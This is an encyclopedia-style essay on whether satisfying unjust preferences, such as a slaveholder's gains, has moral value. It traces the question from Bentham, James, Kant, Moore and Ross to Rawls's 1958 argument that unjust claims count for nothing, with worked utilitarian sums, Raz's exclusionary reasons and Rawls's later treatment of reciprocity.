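# Whether satisfying unjust preferences has any moral value

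## The question, and how it stood before 1958

Moral philosophers disagree about whether satisfying an unjust preference has any moral value. A preference is unjust here if nobody can satisfy it without breaking principles that everyone living under a set of shared rules could fairly accept. The motive behind it may be cruel, greedy or ordinary. The usual example is a slaveholder who wants the income from forced labour and gets it. Hardly anyone now thinks his gain makes slavery acceptable. The harder question is whether it counts in favour of slavery even a little, so that a person judging the institution should weigh it against the slaves' losses and find that the losses are larger.

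Some people count the gain from satisfying an unjust preference but think something bigger outweighs it. Others exclude it from the count altogether. The American philosopher John Rawls argued for exclusion in 1958, against utilitarianism, the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being. Both sides condemn slavery as it existed, but for those who say the gain is outweighed, that condemnation depends on the size of the gains and losses, which could have been different. The same issue comes up wherever somebody adds together what people want, as in economics and, more recently, in the training of AI systems on human preferences.

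### How a utilitarian sum works

A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a person's preference that *p* as satisfied if and only if *p*. If a slaveholder living abroad wants his agent to bank the money, his preference is satisfied when the agent does so, some weeks before the letter reaches him.

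Utilitarians first valued pleasure rather than the fulfilment of preferences. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who gave the classical doctrine its most careful form, took the right act to be the one with the "greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain" for everyone affected (quoted in Skelton 2019, *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*). The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross noticed that this combines the view that whatever produces the most good is right with the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself (Ross 1930, *What Makes Right Acts Right?*). Later utilitarians mostly kept the first view but replaced pleasure with the fulfilment of preferences (Tomasik 2006, *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*). Economists liked the change because people's choices, which an observer can record, reveal their preferences.

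Both versions are forms of welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off each individual is in it. Welfarism includes an easily missed step from what is good *for a person* to what is *morally valuable*. Calling the income good for the slaveholder means that his life goes better with it, whereas calling it morally valuable means that the world is to that extent better and that other people have some reason to want him to have it. Zinke writes that rationality requires people to maximise their own welfare, while morality, for a utilitarian, requires them to maximise everybody's.

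The introduction to *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982), edited by Miller and Williams, describes a reason Henry West found in John Stuart Mill for the first kind of good to turn into the second. West argues that when A desires his own happiness, this shows that the happiness is a good located in A, not merely that it looks good from A's point of view. Goods located in different people are still goods, and one can add them up. On this view, the slaveholder's gain is a good that is located in a slaveholder. John Marshall, in the same collection, doubts that anyone can sensibly speak of a sum of happiness. He takes Mill to mean that each person has an equal *claim* to happiness, which brings Mill close to Rawls. Marshall grants that Mill's text supports both interpretations.

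The sum itself is simple. Give each person one number for how well off he or she is, count every person's number equally, and add:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

For a utilitarian of Sidgwick's kind, each u is the person's pleasure minus pain. For a preference utilitarian, it is the strength of the person's satisfied preferences minus the strength of the frustrated ones. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that if someone's choices among gambles meet four conditions, a numerical scale can represent those choices. But the scale is fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying every number by a positive constant and adding another constant gives a scale that represents the same choices. So choices alone cannot settle whether the master's ten units equal the slave's ten. Tomasik says that a utilitarian has to supply the common scale by a further judgement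 of value. The discussion below assumes that someone has supplied it.

Now let one master gain *g* from slavery, and let each of his *n* slaves lose *l*, compared with a world in which they work as free labourers. Slavery changes the sum by

g − n·l

This expression does not show where *g* came from. The number would be the same if the man had gained as much from a good harvest on land he worked himself. What people desire helps determine the numbers but has no further effect on the result. If the gain is excluded, the expression becomes −n·l, however large *g* is.

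The two expressions usually have the same sign, but they differ in two ways. If *n* is small enough, or *g* large enough, the first becomes positive, and slavery is then the better option by that calculation. Even when the first is negative, it counts the master's loss of *g* against abolition.

Preference utilitarians are open about this indifference. Zinke describes a couple, Ann and Ben, who can afford only one honeymoon and disagree about whether to spend it in the mountains or by the sea, and notes in a footnote that cases of "perverse desires" have the same structure. If Cen wants to torture the cat, Cen's preference conflicts with the cat's. Tomasik imagines a universe with two inhabitants, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy, who cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy cares twice as much, her view gets twice the consideration and nobody builds towers.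 The calculation would be the same if they disagreed about something worse than dominoes.

Zinke observes that when two preferences conflict, one way to raise total satisfaction is to change one of them. She had honeymooners in mind, but the total would also rise greatly if a master could bring his slaves to want their servitude. She doubts that preference utilitarians can find a reason within their own theory to satisfy people's existing desires before replacing them.

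### Bentham and James: every satisfaction counts

Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer who founded the utilitarian school, argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that every sort of pleasure is good in itself, and that pleasure is the only good. He thought a motive is just the prospect of some pleasure or pain acting on a person, so no motive is bad in itself. People call a motive bad because of what it tends to produce.

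In a footnote, Bentham took up the hardest case, a man who acts from ill will because he enjoys the thought of his enemy suffering. Even this "wretched pleasure", Bentham wrote, is good taken by itself. It may be faint or short, and it is bound to be "impure", his word for a pleasure mixed with pain or likely to bring pain after it. But for as long as the man feels it, and leaving aside the harm that may follow, Bentham held that it is as good as any other pleasure of the same intensity. He expected the pleasures of malice to be outweighed by the pain they involve nearly every time, but he refused to count a pleasure for less because of its source.

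Bentham treated slavery the same way. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he wrote that slavery is certainly agreeable to the masters, since they could end it at once if they wished, and certainly disagreeable to the slaves, since only restraint keeps them in it. He thought it absurd to reason about people's happiness without reference to their own desires and feelings. He conceded that if each master had exactly one slave, one might hesitate to say which side prevailed, and the good might nearly equal the evil. In the terms used above, *n* is 1 and *g* is close to *l*. But in real slavery one man owns hundreds or thousands, so many people bear the disadvantages for the advantage of one.

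His second argument was that free workers would produce everything the master lost and more. A labourer who works in fear learns to hide his strength, and a slave who works harder only raises what his master expects of him.

These are good arguments against slavery, and Bentham wanted it ended. But he counts the master's *g* throughout, and this affects his advice. He thought emancipation should be gradual and, as far as possible, advantageous to the owner. Slaves might buy their freedom by agreement, or a tenth of them, chosen by lot, might go free each time an estate changed hands. This advice is partly prudence about violence and disorder, and partly what one would expect from a reformer who thinks the masters are losing something that counts. Rosen (2005) reports the modern critic Douglas Long's complaint that Bentham's economic writings on slavery relied on the productivity of free labour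 and made no mention of "dignity, humanity, or rights."

About a century after Bentham, the American philosopher William James counted demands rather than pleasures, which brings his view closer to the one Rawls would attack. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an address published in 1891, James argued that nothing is good or bad except as some conscious being feels it to be so. He concluded that there is some obligation wherever someone actually makes a claim, and none otherwise. He called it a superstition to suppose, as people tend to, that a claim needs a further property, "validity", before it binds anyone. The only possible proof that a creature's demand ought not to be satisfied for its own sake, he said, would be another creature's conflicting demand.

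James accepted the implication that the slaveholder's claim creates an obligation, which the slaves' opposing claims defeat. He held that the essence of good is "simply to satisfy demand," and that the best act is the one that leaves the least dissatisfaction. On his account, slavery and judicial torture gave way because people complained, and society now accommodates more ideals than before, although "some one's ideals are unquestionably the worse off for each improvement." A clear weakness of this view is that it judges an arrangement by how much outcry it provokes, and people who are frightened enough do not cry out.

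James himself supplied a case that fits badly with the rest of his view. Suppose that millions could be permanently happy on the one condition that a lost soul, far away, lived a life of lonely torture. He thought people would feel at once how hideous it would be to accept such a bargain and enjoy the happiness it brought. James used the example to discuss where moral feelings come from and did not carry it into his account of obligation. Under his counting rule, this revulsion can count only as one more demand, weighted by its strength.

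### Kant, Moore and Ross: happiness in the wrong place

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant denied that happiness is always good. He wrote that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage, wealth, health and happiness are all worth wishing for, but all can become harmful in someone whose will is bad. A villain's coolness, for example, makes him both more dangerous and more abominable to look at. Kant says that a rational and impartial spectator can take no satisfaction in the unbroken prosperity of a being without any trace of a good will, and so a good will seems to be the condition even of being worthy of happiness.

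Bentham would have added the villain's happiness to the total and subtracted the harm of his crimes. Kant makes the good will a condition of approving of the happiness at all, which is much like excluding it. But the condition applies to the whole person, so its scope is awkward. It casts doubt on every pleasure a wicked man has, including a walk or a decent dinner, which harm nobody. It also gives no particular reason to object to what a well-meaning man gains from an unjust arrangement. Kant has other grounds for condemning slavery, above all his ban on treating people merely as means, but he does not use them in the passage about the spectator.

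The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore went after Bentham's arithmetic directly, and as a member of the family: Skelton counts both Sidgwick and Moore as utilitarians of some version. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore relied on a principle about what he called organic unities. The value of a whole, he held, need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, or even be proportional to it. One can write the idea as

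value on the whole = values of the parts + value of their combination

where the last term can be large and negative. Moore could therefore go some way with Bentham about the wretched pleasure taken by itself. He doubted that an emotion cut off from its object has much value in either direction. His objection was to carrying that figure over unchanged into a whole that also contains the thought of somebody's agony.

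His argument starts from a thought experiment. Imagine a universe made up solely of minds absorbed in cruelty, with no prospect that any of them will ever attend to anything else. Moore thought that one could not avoid judging it far worse than no universe at all. He then raised the natural objection, that perhaps what people really disapprove of is the victims' pain. He had two replies. Hold the amount of pain fixed and increase the delight that someone takes in it, and the state of things gets worse. And cruelty is just as odious when the pain is purely imaginary, so the victims' suffering cannot be the whole explanation. (J. J. C. Smart would later give a sadist an imaginary victim and draw the opposite conclusion.)

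The first reply is better because it changes only the pleasure. It still rests on a judgement that Moore expected every reflective person to share, and Bentham had already offered a rejoinder. He complained that calling a motive lust or avarice condemns it before anyone has looked at its effects. "Cruelty" is surely another such name. A Benthamite can say that malice does harm so regularly that people still recoil from it in an example designed to remove the harm. Another thought experiment seems unlikely to settle the matter, because each side can explain the other's reaction.

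Moore held that a cruel pleasure makes things worse than if it had been absent, and worse still as it grows. His position therefore also differs from exclusion, which counts such a pleasure as zero. Similarly, he held that adding pain to a vicious state of mind can make the whole better, provided the pain is not too intense, and he thought this might vindicate retributive punishment.

Ross accepted the point about cruelty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that pleasure is only *prima facie* good, meaning good unless something about the case defeats it, because he judged the pleasures people take in lust or cruelty to be bad. His distinctive contribution, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), was a comparison of two imaginary worlds with the same totals of pleasure, pain, virtue and vice. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in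 the second this is reversed. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first world much better.

Each of Ross's worlds can be reduced to two people. In the first, the virtuous person is at +10 and the vicious one at −10; in the second, they trade places. Both worlds sum to zero. Giving extra weight to the worse off does not help either, because each world has one person at +10 and one at −10, and any rule that ignores who is who ranks them equally. Ranking the worlds as Ross did requires information that welfarism discards. In a later book, he described justice as a "situational" good, one that, in a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "would involve relations between individuals" instead of states of any one individual. Of everything these writers said, this comes nearest to Rawls, but the relation that Ross's two worlds illustrate is the fit between a person's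 happiness and that person's character.

Two slaveholders might draw the same income. One enjoys the whippings. The other inherited the estate, dislikes cruelty, and spends the money on his children's schooling. Moore's argument implies that the first man's enjoyment is bad, but it doesn't apply to the second man's, because he enjoys the schooling, which is not evil. For Kant and Ross, the second man's character matters. If it is decent by the ordinary tests of honesty and kindness, their remarks on undeserved happiness give no reason to discount his income. One can reply that no decent man lives off slaves. That may well be right, but it judges the man by assuming that slavery is wrong, which the argument was supposed to show.

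The mild slaveholder and the brutal one make exactly the same demand. Each requires other people to work for him without return and expects the law to enforce this. Rawls used the word "claim" for a demand of this sort, which one person makes on others, or on the rules they share, in the name of his own interests. In 1958 he proposed judging that claim and asking whether either man could have acknowledged it if somebody else had pressed it on him.

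## 1958: Rawls's argument that unjust claims count for nothing

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) argued that fairness is the basic idea in justice and that classical utilitarianism cannot account for it. He was then teaching at Cornell, and had presented a version less than half as long to the American Philosophical Association the previous December. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he spent his career trying to combine freedom and equality in one conception of justice, and the articles he published between 1958 and 1969 were the first version of this project.

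Rawls considered only the justice of practices, by which he meant activities defined by rules that set up positions, rights and duties. Games, trials, markets, slavery and systems of property are all practices. He asked whether there should be masters at all, not whether a particular master acts justly in selling a particular slave. He also treated justice as only one of the virtues a practice can have, since a practice may be inefficient or degrading without being unjust.

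### The general position

Rawls asks the reader to imagine people who already live under a set of practices and are mostly self-interested. (He thought it more realistic to picture them as families than as individuals.) They know their own interests fairly well and can work out what a change in the rules would bring. Within limits, they don't become miserable just because others are better off. Their needs are similar enough that they can gain by cooperating, and none of them is strong enough to dominate the others.

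From time to time these people discuss whether anyone has a legitimate complaint about the rules, but first they settle how they will judge complaints. Each person proposes the principles he would like the group to apply to his own complaints, knowing that it will also apply them to everyone else's. The principles they accept will also bind them later, in circumstances that nobody can foresee. A landowner might like the principle that landowners vote twice, but he may lose his land, and the principle would still apply. Rawls compared this to designing a practice in which "his enemy were to assign him his place." He called the whole arrangement the general position.

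He thought that people in this position would naturally acknowledge two principles. The first gives everyone who takes part in a practice or is affected by it an equal right to the most extensive liberty compatible with a like liberty for all. The second allows an inequality only if people can reasonably expect it to work out for everyone's advantage, and only if the better positions are open to all. For an inequality to work out for everyone's advantage, a typical person in each position must have reason to prefer his prospects with it to his prospects without it, so nobody can defend an inequality by showing that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Rawls described this restriction as his main change to the utilitarian principle. He claimed to have proved only that people could settle on these principles, not that they would.

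Rawls assumed self-interest because questions of justice come up when people press competing claims, and an association of saints would hardly have any. He did not think that people are always selfish. The commitment in advance represents what it is to have a morality, because someone who has a morality acknowledges principles even when they go against him.

Rawls used a long footnote to discuss what happens without that commitment. Three years earlier, the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had tried to use game theory to work out fair divisions. In his example, Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they have to divide the evenings between them. Matthew would rather have both of them playing at once than neither, and Luke prefers the reverse. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Luke has more to fear from this than Matthew does. Braithwaite's method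 gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. If their preferences about noise were reversed, Luke would have the advantage.

Rawls then changed the instruments, making Matthew a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. By the same method, it would then be fair for Matthew to drum whenever and as often as he likes. Rawls objected, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness."

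Neither musician wants anything wicked. Matthew gets his nine extra evenings only because he minds noise less. Rawls thought Braithwaite was wrong to begin with the particular case and accept each man's preferences and position as final. In the general position, neither man could count on being the one who tolerates noise better in the next dispute, so neither would have much reason to propose a division according to threats. Braithwaite was solving a bargaining problem, and a utilitarian need not agree with his answer, since adding up satisfactions does not reward threats as such. But like Braithwaite, a utilitarian takes people's preferences as they are and works out the right division from them.

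### The argument in six steps

Where this conception of justice applies, Rawls wrote, there is "no moral value in the satisfaction of a claim incompatible with it." He gave his reasons in one dense paragraph, which comes to this:

1. A practice is just when it accords with fair principles, meaning principles that all who live under it could acknowledge to one another without knowing how they will be placed.
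2. An unjust claim conflicts with those principles, so people cannot mutually acknowledge it. The person who presses it would not acknowledge it if somebody else pressed it on him.
3. He therefore has no ground for complaint if the others deny it.
4. The person on whom he presses it does have a ground for complaint if they grant it.
5. It makes no sense to grant a claim whose denial gives nobody a complaint in preference to a claim whose denial does give somebody one.
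6. So the satisfaction of an unjust claim is no reason for having a practice, and anyone who adds up the merits of the practice must leave it out.

The condition in step 2 is reciprocity, which means that a person may press on others only claims he would acknowledge if they pressed them on him. Rawls added that granting an unjust claim requires coercion, because one side has to force the other to accept a claim it will not acknowledge.

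Rawls's argument is about claims, and it applies to preferences only through them. A slaveholder's desire for money is ordinary, but he unjustly demands that other people work for him without return. If he earned the same money by hiring free workers, he would satisfy the same desire, and the argument would give no reason against counting it.

Rawls's argument also deals with the two slaveholders who caused difficulty for Moore, Kant and Ross. Both make the same unjust claim, so neither income counts. A wicked man's country walk still counts, because in taking it he demands nothing from anyone that he would refuse to others.

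Rawls noticed that he had treated envy in a similar way. He assumed that the people in the general position are largely free of it, and he suggested in a footnote that unfounded envy, within limits, need not count, just as the satisfaction of unjust interests does not.

### Slavery, with and without the holders' gains

Suppose 100 people could live either under free labour or under slavery. Under slavery, 90 of them jointly own the other 10. Compared with free labour, each slaveholder gains 2 and each slave loses 20. Now suppose the slaveholders feed the slaves better, so that each slave loses only 15.

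| | Slaves lose 20 each | Slaves lose 15 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holders' gains | +180 | +180 |
| Slaves' losses | −200 | −150 |
| Total with the holders' gains counted | −20 | +30 |
| Total with the holders' gains excluded | −200 | −150 |

A utilitarian who counts everyone's gains and losses condemns slavery in the first case but approves of it in the second, even though the people who get better food are still enslaved. If the utilitarian excludes the slaveholders' gains, slavery comes out worse than free labour in both cases, however large those gains are.

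(Bentham expected slaves to outnumber masters heavily. The ratio here goes the other way in order to separate the two methods.)

Rawls said it would be absurd to suggest that the classical utilitarians approved of slavery. He objected to a kind of argument their theory allows, even when it leads to the right verdict. In the case where the total is −20, they reach that verdict because the slaves happen to lose 20 and not 15. Rawls thought slavery is always unjust, and a calculation of this sort can only show that it is unjust when the losses outweigh the gains.

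A total of −20 also makes slavery look like a minor misfortune, since one free farmer who loses 20 in a bad harvest changes the total by the same amount. The slaves have lost 200, but the holders' gain of 180 cancels most of that loss. Rawls denied that the holders' gains mitigate the injustice in any way, so for him counting them against the slaves' losses is as much a mistake as reaching the wrong verdict on slavery.

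He also asked what one participant in a practice could say to another. If a slave complains that slavery is unjust, a slaveholder might reply that it still produces the greatest satisfaction of desire. Even if this were true, it would not answer the complaint. Rawls conceded that someone who argues this way is perhaps not making "a wildly irrelevant remark", but he called the argument a moral fallacy.

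Tolerating slavery for a time can be excusable. Rawls mentioned a society that has inherited slavery and has to dismantle it piece by piece, and he allowed that slavery might conceivably be an advance on earlier institutions. But the owners' profit is never part of the excuse. An abolitionist who accepts this can still go slowly to prevent bloodshed, but he has no reason of justice to make emancipation as advantageous as possible to the owners, as Bentham wished.

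Excluding the slaveholders' gains and adding up the rest would not always give the right answer. Suppose that a hundred people abroad each gain 2 because the slaves make cheap cloth. If those gains count, the total in the second case rises from −150 to +50. One could also exclude the buyers' gains, because nobody in the general position would acknowledge a principle that lets some people force others to work so that cloth is cheap. Rawls can condemn slavery without this arithmetic, though. Slavery fails both of his principles because the slaves have less liberty than the others and are worse off for it. Excluding the gains matters because it blocks a defence someone might offer afterwards.

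### The utilitarian's answers in 1958

Rawls thought classical utilitarians were better prepared for this objection than people sometimes suppose. They usually assumed that people have similar capacities for satisfaction, and that each additional good adds less to a person's well-being the more that person already has. On those assumptions, moving goods from rich to poor tends to raise total well-being. This creates a presumption in favour of equality, and the figures in the right-hand column above would be rare.

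Rawls doubted that these assumptions are true as psychology. He thought utilitarians would do better to adopt them as moral principles, but that they would still make the same mistake of treating the slaveholder's satisfaction as valuable in itself and weighing it against the slave's loss.

A utilitarian can also accept everything said so far about the ordinary meaning of "justice". Slavery is always unjust in that sense, he may say, but principles of justice are rules of thumb that usually produce the most satisfaction. Where slavery really would produce the most, it is right, and the everyday opinion to the contrary is an error. It is a useful error, because it protects rules that generally do a lot of good. (R. M. Hare would later defend slavery's critics along broadly these lines, without giving up the sum.)

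Rawls replied that utilitarians imagine a central administrator who makes decisions much as a businessman decides how much of each commodity to produce. The administrator sees people as separate recipients of the benefits he could distribute. Rawls agreed that some decisions are like this, such as those about public order and national defence. But people who live under shared rules also make claims on one another, and the administrator does not consider whether they could justify those claims to each other.

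A committed utilitarian can reply that impartiality simply requires treating people as separate recipients, and that what they are prepared to say to one another is irrelevant. Rawls has identified a real difference between the two views, but whether it counts against utilitarianism depends on whether rules need a justification that each participant could accept from the others. Rawls gives only part of an argument for that requirement here.

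Rawls thought utilitarians could define each person's utility so that satisfying an unjust interest adds nothing to it. In the notation used earlier, the master's *u* would no longer include *g*. This would keep the form of their theory, he said, but "change its inspiration altogether as a moral conception." Bentham had tried to derive justice from the total of satisfaction. Under the new definition, one must know what justice requires before calculating the total, so the total cannot explain why justice requires what it does. Several later theorists nevertheless removed some preferences before adding up the rest.

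Rawls made the same criticism of economists in a footnote. Many of them had by then given up measuring amounts of satisfaction and worked only with the order in which people rank their options. Rawls thought they still assumed that individual preferences have value as such. He objected to this assumption in an analysis of justice, though not as a simplification for studying economic policy, where it may be necessary.

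### Excluded, outweighed and undercut

Rawls wrote that the slaveholder's gains have "no weight at all which requires that they be overridden." It is not immediately clear how a real gain can have no weight. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more precise account of such cases with his idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, retells Raz's example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will choose their son's school by looking only at the son's interests. Suppose all the reasons together, including cost and wider social justice, favour the public school, but the son's interests favour a private one. Colin ought to choose the private school because his promise stops the other considerations from bearing on his decision, though it adds nothing to the merits of that school.

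Raz held that an exclusionary reason governs what may motivate a person. Adams thinks this makes exclusion depend on something people cannot control, since they can choose what to do but not, in the required way, which reason to do it for. He prefers to say that exclusion governs what can justify a choice. This fits Rawls better, because Rawls was discussing what counts toward a practice's merits, whatever anyone's motives are.

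Adams explains the idea with the American rule that a jury may not use a confession the police obtained by violating the defendant's rights. The confession may be real and even true, but it cannot count towards this verdict, and a longer and more detailed one would be just as useless to the prosecution. Excluding a confession in this way differs from outweighing or undercutting it. A solid alibi could outweigh a confession, while news that the defendant never made it would undercut it by leaving no confession to weigh.

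The holders' gain of 180 can fail to justify slavery in the same three ways. The slaves' loss of 200 may outweigh it. It may be undercut, for instance if the crop fails and the holders gain nothing. Or it may be excluded, in which case the holders do gain, and want the gain, but it has no bearing on whether to have slavery.

Increasing a gain shows whether it is outweighed or excluded. If the slaveholders' gains count, a gain of a little over 2.2 for each holder is enough to give slavery the better total when each slave loses 20, and about 1.7 is enough when each slave loses 15. If the gains are excluded, they cannot give slavery the better total, however large they are.

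Rawls also gave an argument about undercutting, though he did not separate it from the rest. He wrote that to the extent that a slaveholder recognises slavery as unjust, he will not want its advantages. A legislator would then be wrong to support slavery for the sake of benefits that slaveholders don't want. This may be true of a repentant slaveholder, but he no longer has the preference in question. The difficult case is a slaveholder who still wants the money.

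Some philosophers doubt that exclusion is distinct from weight. *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* contains the objection that examples of exclusion in a strong sense are extremely hard to find, while exclusion in any weaker sense looks the same as weight. Rawls's wording encourages this doubt, since he says both that unjust claims are without weight and that principles of justice have "absolute weight" against the greatest satisfaction of desire. An absolute weight would defeat any gain on the other side even if the gain still counted for something, so we cannot distinguish exclusion from an absolute weight by making the gain larger.

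Adams reports a further objection from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, that people lack this sort of power over morality. If suffering is bad in itself, no law can make it stop mattering. Bentham could make the same argument about pleasure. If the holder's satisfaction is good in itself, no agreement about complaints can make it worthless.

Adams answers that a reason excluded from one choice can still count in others. A teacher's liking for a student is a good reason to have lunch with him but no reason to raise his grade. Fairness in general works this way. A fair employer leaves an applicant's religion out of the decision entirely, rather than giving it little weight, and this is part of what makes him fair. If that is right, the slaveholder's gains could be irrelevant to whether to have slavery and still be worth something for other purposes. This makes exclusion easier to accept,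 but it is weaker than Rawls's view that satisfying an unjust claim has no moral value.

### From "no complaint" to "no value"

Rain falls on a farmer's field in a dry summer. Nobody owed him rain, and he would have had no complaint against anyone if it had stayed dry, but it is still good that it rained. So step 3 alone cannot show that satisfying an unjust preference has no value. Rawls's defender will point to step 4, since the slave has a complaint against the slaveholder, whereas nobody has a complaint against the farmer for getting rain.

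The two steps together still don't show that satisfying an unjust claim has no moral value. Suppose a boy eats his sister's slice of cake. He would have had no fair complaint if his mother had stopped him, and his sister has one now. It is still natural to say that at least he enjoyed it. But his enjoyment is no argument for a rule that lets boys take their sisters' cake, and Rawls seems right about that. He concluded both that satisfying an unjust claim has no moral value and that it is no reason for having a practice, as if these were the same. His argument supports the second conclusion much better than the first.

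Step 5 has a similar limit. Under it, people must not grant an unjust claim in preference to a just one, but they could also meet this requirement by giving just claims absolute priority and using unjust satisfactions only to break ties. In the choice between slavery and free labour, this gives the same result as excluding the holders' gains. The results differ if a society has to choose between two forms of slavery. Suppose the slaves lose 15 each under both, but each holder gains 2 under one and 3 under the other. Someone who uses unjust satisfactions to break ties has a slight reason to prefer the more profitable form, while someone who excludes them has no reason to prefer either. Step 5 does not favour either view, because the slaves have the same complaint under both forms.

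Rawls might answer that the extra profit is more of what the slaveholders had no right to take. This is a reason not to count the profit in favour of the system. It would also be a reason to think the profit has no value at all, but only if the value of a satisfaction depends on the relations between people from which it arose, and Bentham rejected that.

### The sincere slaveholder

Rawls wrote that the slaveholder has no moral title to his advantages "by his own admission", because he is no more prepared than the slave to acknowledge the principle on which their positions rest. But an actual slaveholder might not admit this. He might sincerely believe that slavery is just and say that he would accept it if he had been born a slave. He would then seem to satisfy reciprocity, since he would be pressing only a claim that he would acknowledge from others.

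Even if acknowledgment has to be mutual, the slaves' refusal to give theirs doesn't settle the dispute, because this slaveholder also refuses to acknowledge the principle of equal liberty. The dispute has to be settled by which principles people could acknowledge in the general position, where they don't know how they will be placed. The slaveholder's actual convictions, however sincere, don't affect that. His "own admission" then becomes one he would make in the general position. This saves the argument, but makes it depend on whether Rawls was right about what people would accept there.

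He may not have been. Suppose someone in the general position thinks that he is equally likely to turn out to be any of the hundred people in the example, and that the slaves lose 15 each. He has nine chances in ten of gaining 2 and one chance in ten of losing 15, so on average he can expect

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 15 = +0.3

A self-interested person who goes by averages would accept slavery on these terms, since the average gain is the utilitarian's +30 divided by a hundred people. Rawls's people are more careful because they cannot know the odds in later cases and have bound themselves in advance. If they choose as though an enemy will assign their places, they look only at the loss of 15 and reject slavery. Rawls did not show in 1958 that a rational person has to be so cautious, and he returned to the problem at length in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

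Rawls had another line of thought that bears on the sincere slaveholder. He held that a person who recognises that others are in pain shows it by being ready to help them, and that somebody who never showed any wish to help would not really have recognised their pain. Similarly, he thought that accepting duties of fair play is part of recognising other people as persons with interests and capacities like one's own. Someone who does not accept these duties sees others as complicated objects. Rawls called these remarks "unhappily obscure". They have some force against a slaveholder who has never thought of his slaves as people like himself, but less against one who honestly says that he would put up with the same treatment.

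### "Where it applies"

Rawls said that unjust claims have no moral value "where it applies", meaning where his conception of justice applies. That conception applies to practices and to people who press competing claims on one another. It does not directly cover a man who enjoys imagining his neighbour's ruin, since he is making no claim on anyone. The argument from complaints therefore does not settle whether Moore was right to call such delight bad.

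Rawls also held that the conception applies to slavery, even though slaves did not choose to take part and the people in the general position are roughly equal in power. He argued that people can always propose principles to one another as if they were similarly placed, even when they have no choice about the practice, and that the lack of choice makes changing the practice more urgent. Equality of power describes the situation from which people are to judge a practice, so the people living under it may be very unequal.

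Societies may still disagree about whom to include. Rawls ended the paper by saying that every people presumably has the concept of justice, but that peoples differ in which cases they apply it to and how much importance they give it. A slaveholding society might apply the concept scrupulously among its free citizens but never to its slaves. Its free citizens would then disregard their unjust claims on one another but still count the income they all draw from slavery. Rawls's remarks about recognising persons suggest that he would call this a failure to recognise the slaves as persons, but in 1958 he offered no separate argument about who must be included.

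The problem is most acute with animals, which have interests but cannot propose principles or acknowledge anyone's claims. To use Rawls's argument to exclude Cen's pleasure in torturing the cat, one would have to explain what it means for a person to press a claim on a cat, and how the cat could have a complaint if others granted that claim.

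## From 1971: reciprocity as the test of which claims count

Rawls rewrote the 1958 paper in the summer of 1959 for teaching at Harvard. He did not publish the new version, "Justice as Reciprocity", until 1971, the year of *A Theory of Justice*, so it is closer to the original argument than its date suggests. Moura and Cipriani (2026), in *A centralidade da reciprocidade em Rawls*, think it still adds something important. On their reading, Rawls now took reciprocity to be part of the concept of justice, whereas before it had looked like a feature of his own theory.

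In 1958 Rawls had called fairness the fundamental idea in justice. In the new version he used "fairness" for activities people can choose to join, such as games, trade and collective bargaining, and "justice" where they have no such choice, as with slavery, serfdom, exclusion from the vote, and institutions as pervasive as property and government. Reciprocity is common to both. Komter (2014), in *Idealized versus Real-Life Reciprocity*, quotes Rawls's test, by which a practice satisfies reciprocity if no participant feels that it takes advantage of anyone or makes people give in to claims "which they do not accept as legitimate."

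Rawls defined justice in general as the removal of arbitrary distinctions and a proper balance between competing claims. This definition is of little use until we know which distinctions are arbitrary. Moura and Cipriani answer that a distinction is arbitrary if we cannot justify it to all the participants as a rule that any of them could accept in the others' position. They concede that the general definition does not mention reciprocity, so this is their interpretation. If it is right, a slaveholder who says that justice entitles him to his slaves' labour has misunderstood the concept of justice.

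Sociologists and anthropologists use "reciprocity" differently, to mean the exchange of benefits and the feeling that one ought to return them. Komter points out that in this sense even a master and a slave can have a reciprocal relationship, though a very lopsided one. The slave works, and the master provides food and shelter. Rawls's test ignores what the slave gets back, so doubling the rations would not make the master's claim any less unjust.

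### The right before the good

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) criticised utilitarianism for defining the good independently of the right, for example as the satisfaction of desire, and then defining the right as whatever produces the most good. He called such theories teleological, and thought people find them attractive because a sensible person runs his own life this way, putting up with a hard month now for an easier year later. The utilitarian applies the same reasoning to a whole society, so that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Rawls objected that this ignores the fact that they are different people.

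Anyone who defines the good before considering justice has already counted the slaveholder's satisfaction as good, and must then include it in the sum. Rawls argued that repairing the theory by adding just distribution to the list of goods would leave it without an independent account of the good, because distribution already belongs to the right. He had made much the same point in 1958 about utilitarians who define a person's utility so that unjust gains add nothing to it.

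For Rawls, people first agree on fair principles, which then limit what can count as part of anyone's good. He called this the priority of the right over the good, and illustrated it with a man who enjoys seeing other people with less liberty. A utilitarian must weigh this enjoyment like any other. In Rawls's theory, the man understands that he "has no claim whatever to this enjoyment", because it requires violating a principle he would himself have accepted. More generally, Rawls held that interests that require violating justice "have no value" and so cannot override it.

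He also wrote that the worthlessness of unjust interests partly explains the priority of justice. This seems to reverse his previous point, which used the principles of justice to explain why those interests are worthless. The two statements are compatible if "priority" covers both explanation and precedence. We must know what is just before we can say which satisfactions have value. Justice then easily takes precedence over unjust interests, because satisfying them has no value to weigh against it.

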